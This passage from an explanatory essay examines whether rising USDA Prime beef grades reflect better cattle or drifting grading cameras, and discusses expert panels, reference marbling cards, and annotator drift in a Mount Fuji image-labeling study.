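That explanation is plausible, but a change in the cameras could have had the same effect. Assuming marbling scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, Prime would double as it did if the average carcass gained 37 units of marbling. It would also double if the carcasses stayed the same and every camera read 37 units higher, which the monitoring draft would have allowed. 2017 is also an awkward starting year, because half of the supply went through plants with the faulty camera.

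A steady share wouldn't be reassuring either. If cattle improved while cameras became stricter, the two changes could cancel out.

To find out whether the cattle or the cameras caused the rise in scores, USDA could have a panel of experts score a random mix of ribeye images from 2017 and 2025 with the dates removed. If the experts scored the 2025 carcasses about 37 units higher, better cattle would explain the rise. If they found no difference, the cameras would be the most likely cause. The panel would need to allow for differences in color and sharpness between old and new cameras, which could also affect the experts' scores.

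The intended standard may soon change too. In July 2026, USDA opened a review of beef grades that asked about the Wagyu breeders' petition and about whether to drop the requirement to judge maturity from the carcass when teeth or records show that the animal was under 30 months old. USDA expects that dropping it could let more carcasses into Prime, Choice and Select. The shares of those grades would then rise even if the cattle and cameras stayed the same, and an auditor who didn't know about the new rule might suspect the machines. Comments were due by September 8, and USDA doesn't appear to have announced a decision yet.

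### When the reference moves

Every comparison with experts assumes that the experts' standards have not changed, but even their reference photographs can change. The American Meat Science Association's *New Prime Marbling Cards for Beef Quality Grading* (2024) announced a new picture for Moderately Abundant marbling and the first pictures for the two degrees above it. The cards probably had little effect on which carcasses qualify as Prime, because Prime starts one degree below Moderately Abundant. They could still change the scores that experts give the most marbled carcasses, which would also change a camera's measured error on those carcasses.

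People's judgment can also change when the pictures stay the same. Bible, Qi and Toyoura studied webcam photographs of Mount Fuji in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026). People sort these photographs into perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured, based on how clearly the mountain shows. One of the researchers labeled a reference set in May 2025 and relabeled 232 of its photographs that August, changing the label on 54 percent of those 232.

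The figure probably overstates how far the annotator's standard moved. The May labels had no class for unusable photographs, and only 161 of the 232 photographs received one of the four visibility classes both times. If the other 71 all count as changes, about 54 of the 161 changed, or a third. Of the 161, 94 percent moved by at most one class, and 89 percent did not switch between good and poor views. Still, a third is a lot for one person over three months. A beef expert with reference cards and years of training should do better, but USDA would have to retest its experts to find out.

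Bible and colleagues also used the reference set to monitor other people. When 22 labelers worked through new photographs in early 2026, the software mixed in a reference photograph about one time in ten. Exact agreement with the reference stayed between 45 and 53 percent in the larger sessions, so the labelers showed no sign of drifting, although they often disagreed with the reference. Similarly, USDA requires plant employees who grade under QAD 516 to score images for which experts have already supplied the answers, at least once a quarter.

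The experts could also rescore images from a year earlier to check whether their own standards have drifted. Suppose somebody mixes 100 of these images into the yearly comparison, which shows a camera scoring 20 units above the expert panel, when last year the two agreed. If the same experts now score the old images 15 units lower on average, the panel accounts for most of the gap and the camera for only about 5 units. Recalibrating the camera by the full 20 units would make it follow the experts' drift.
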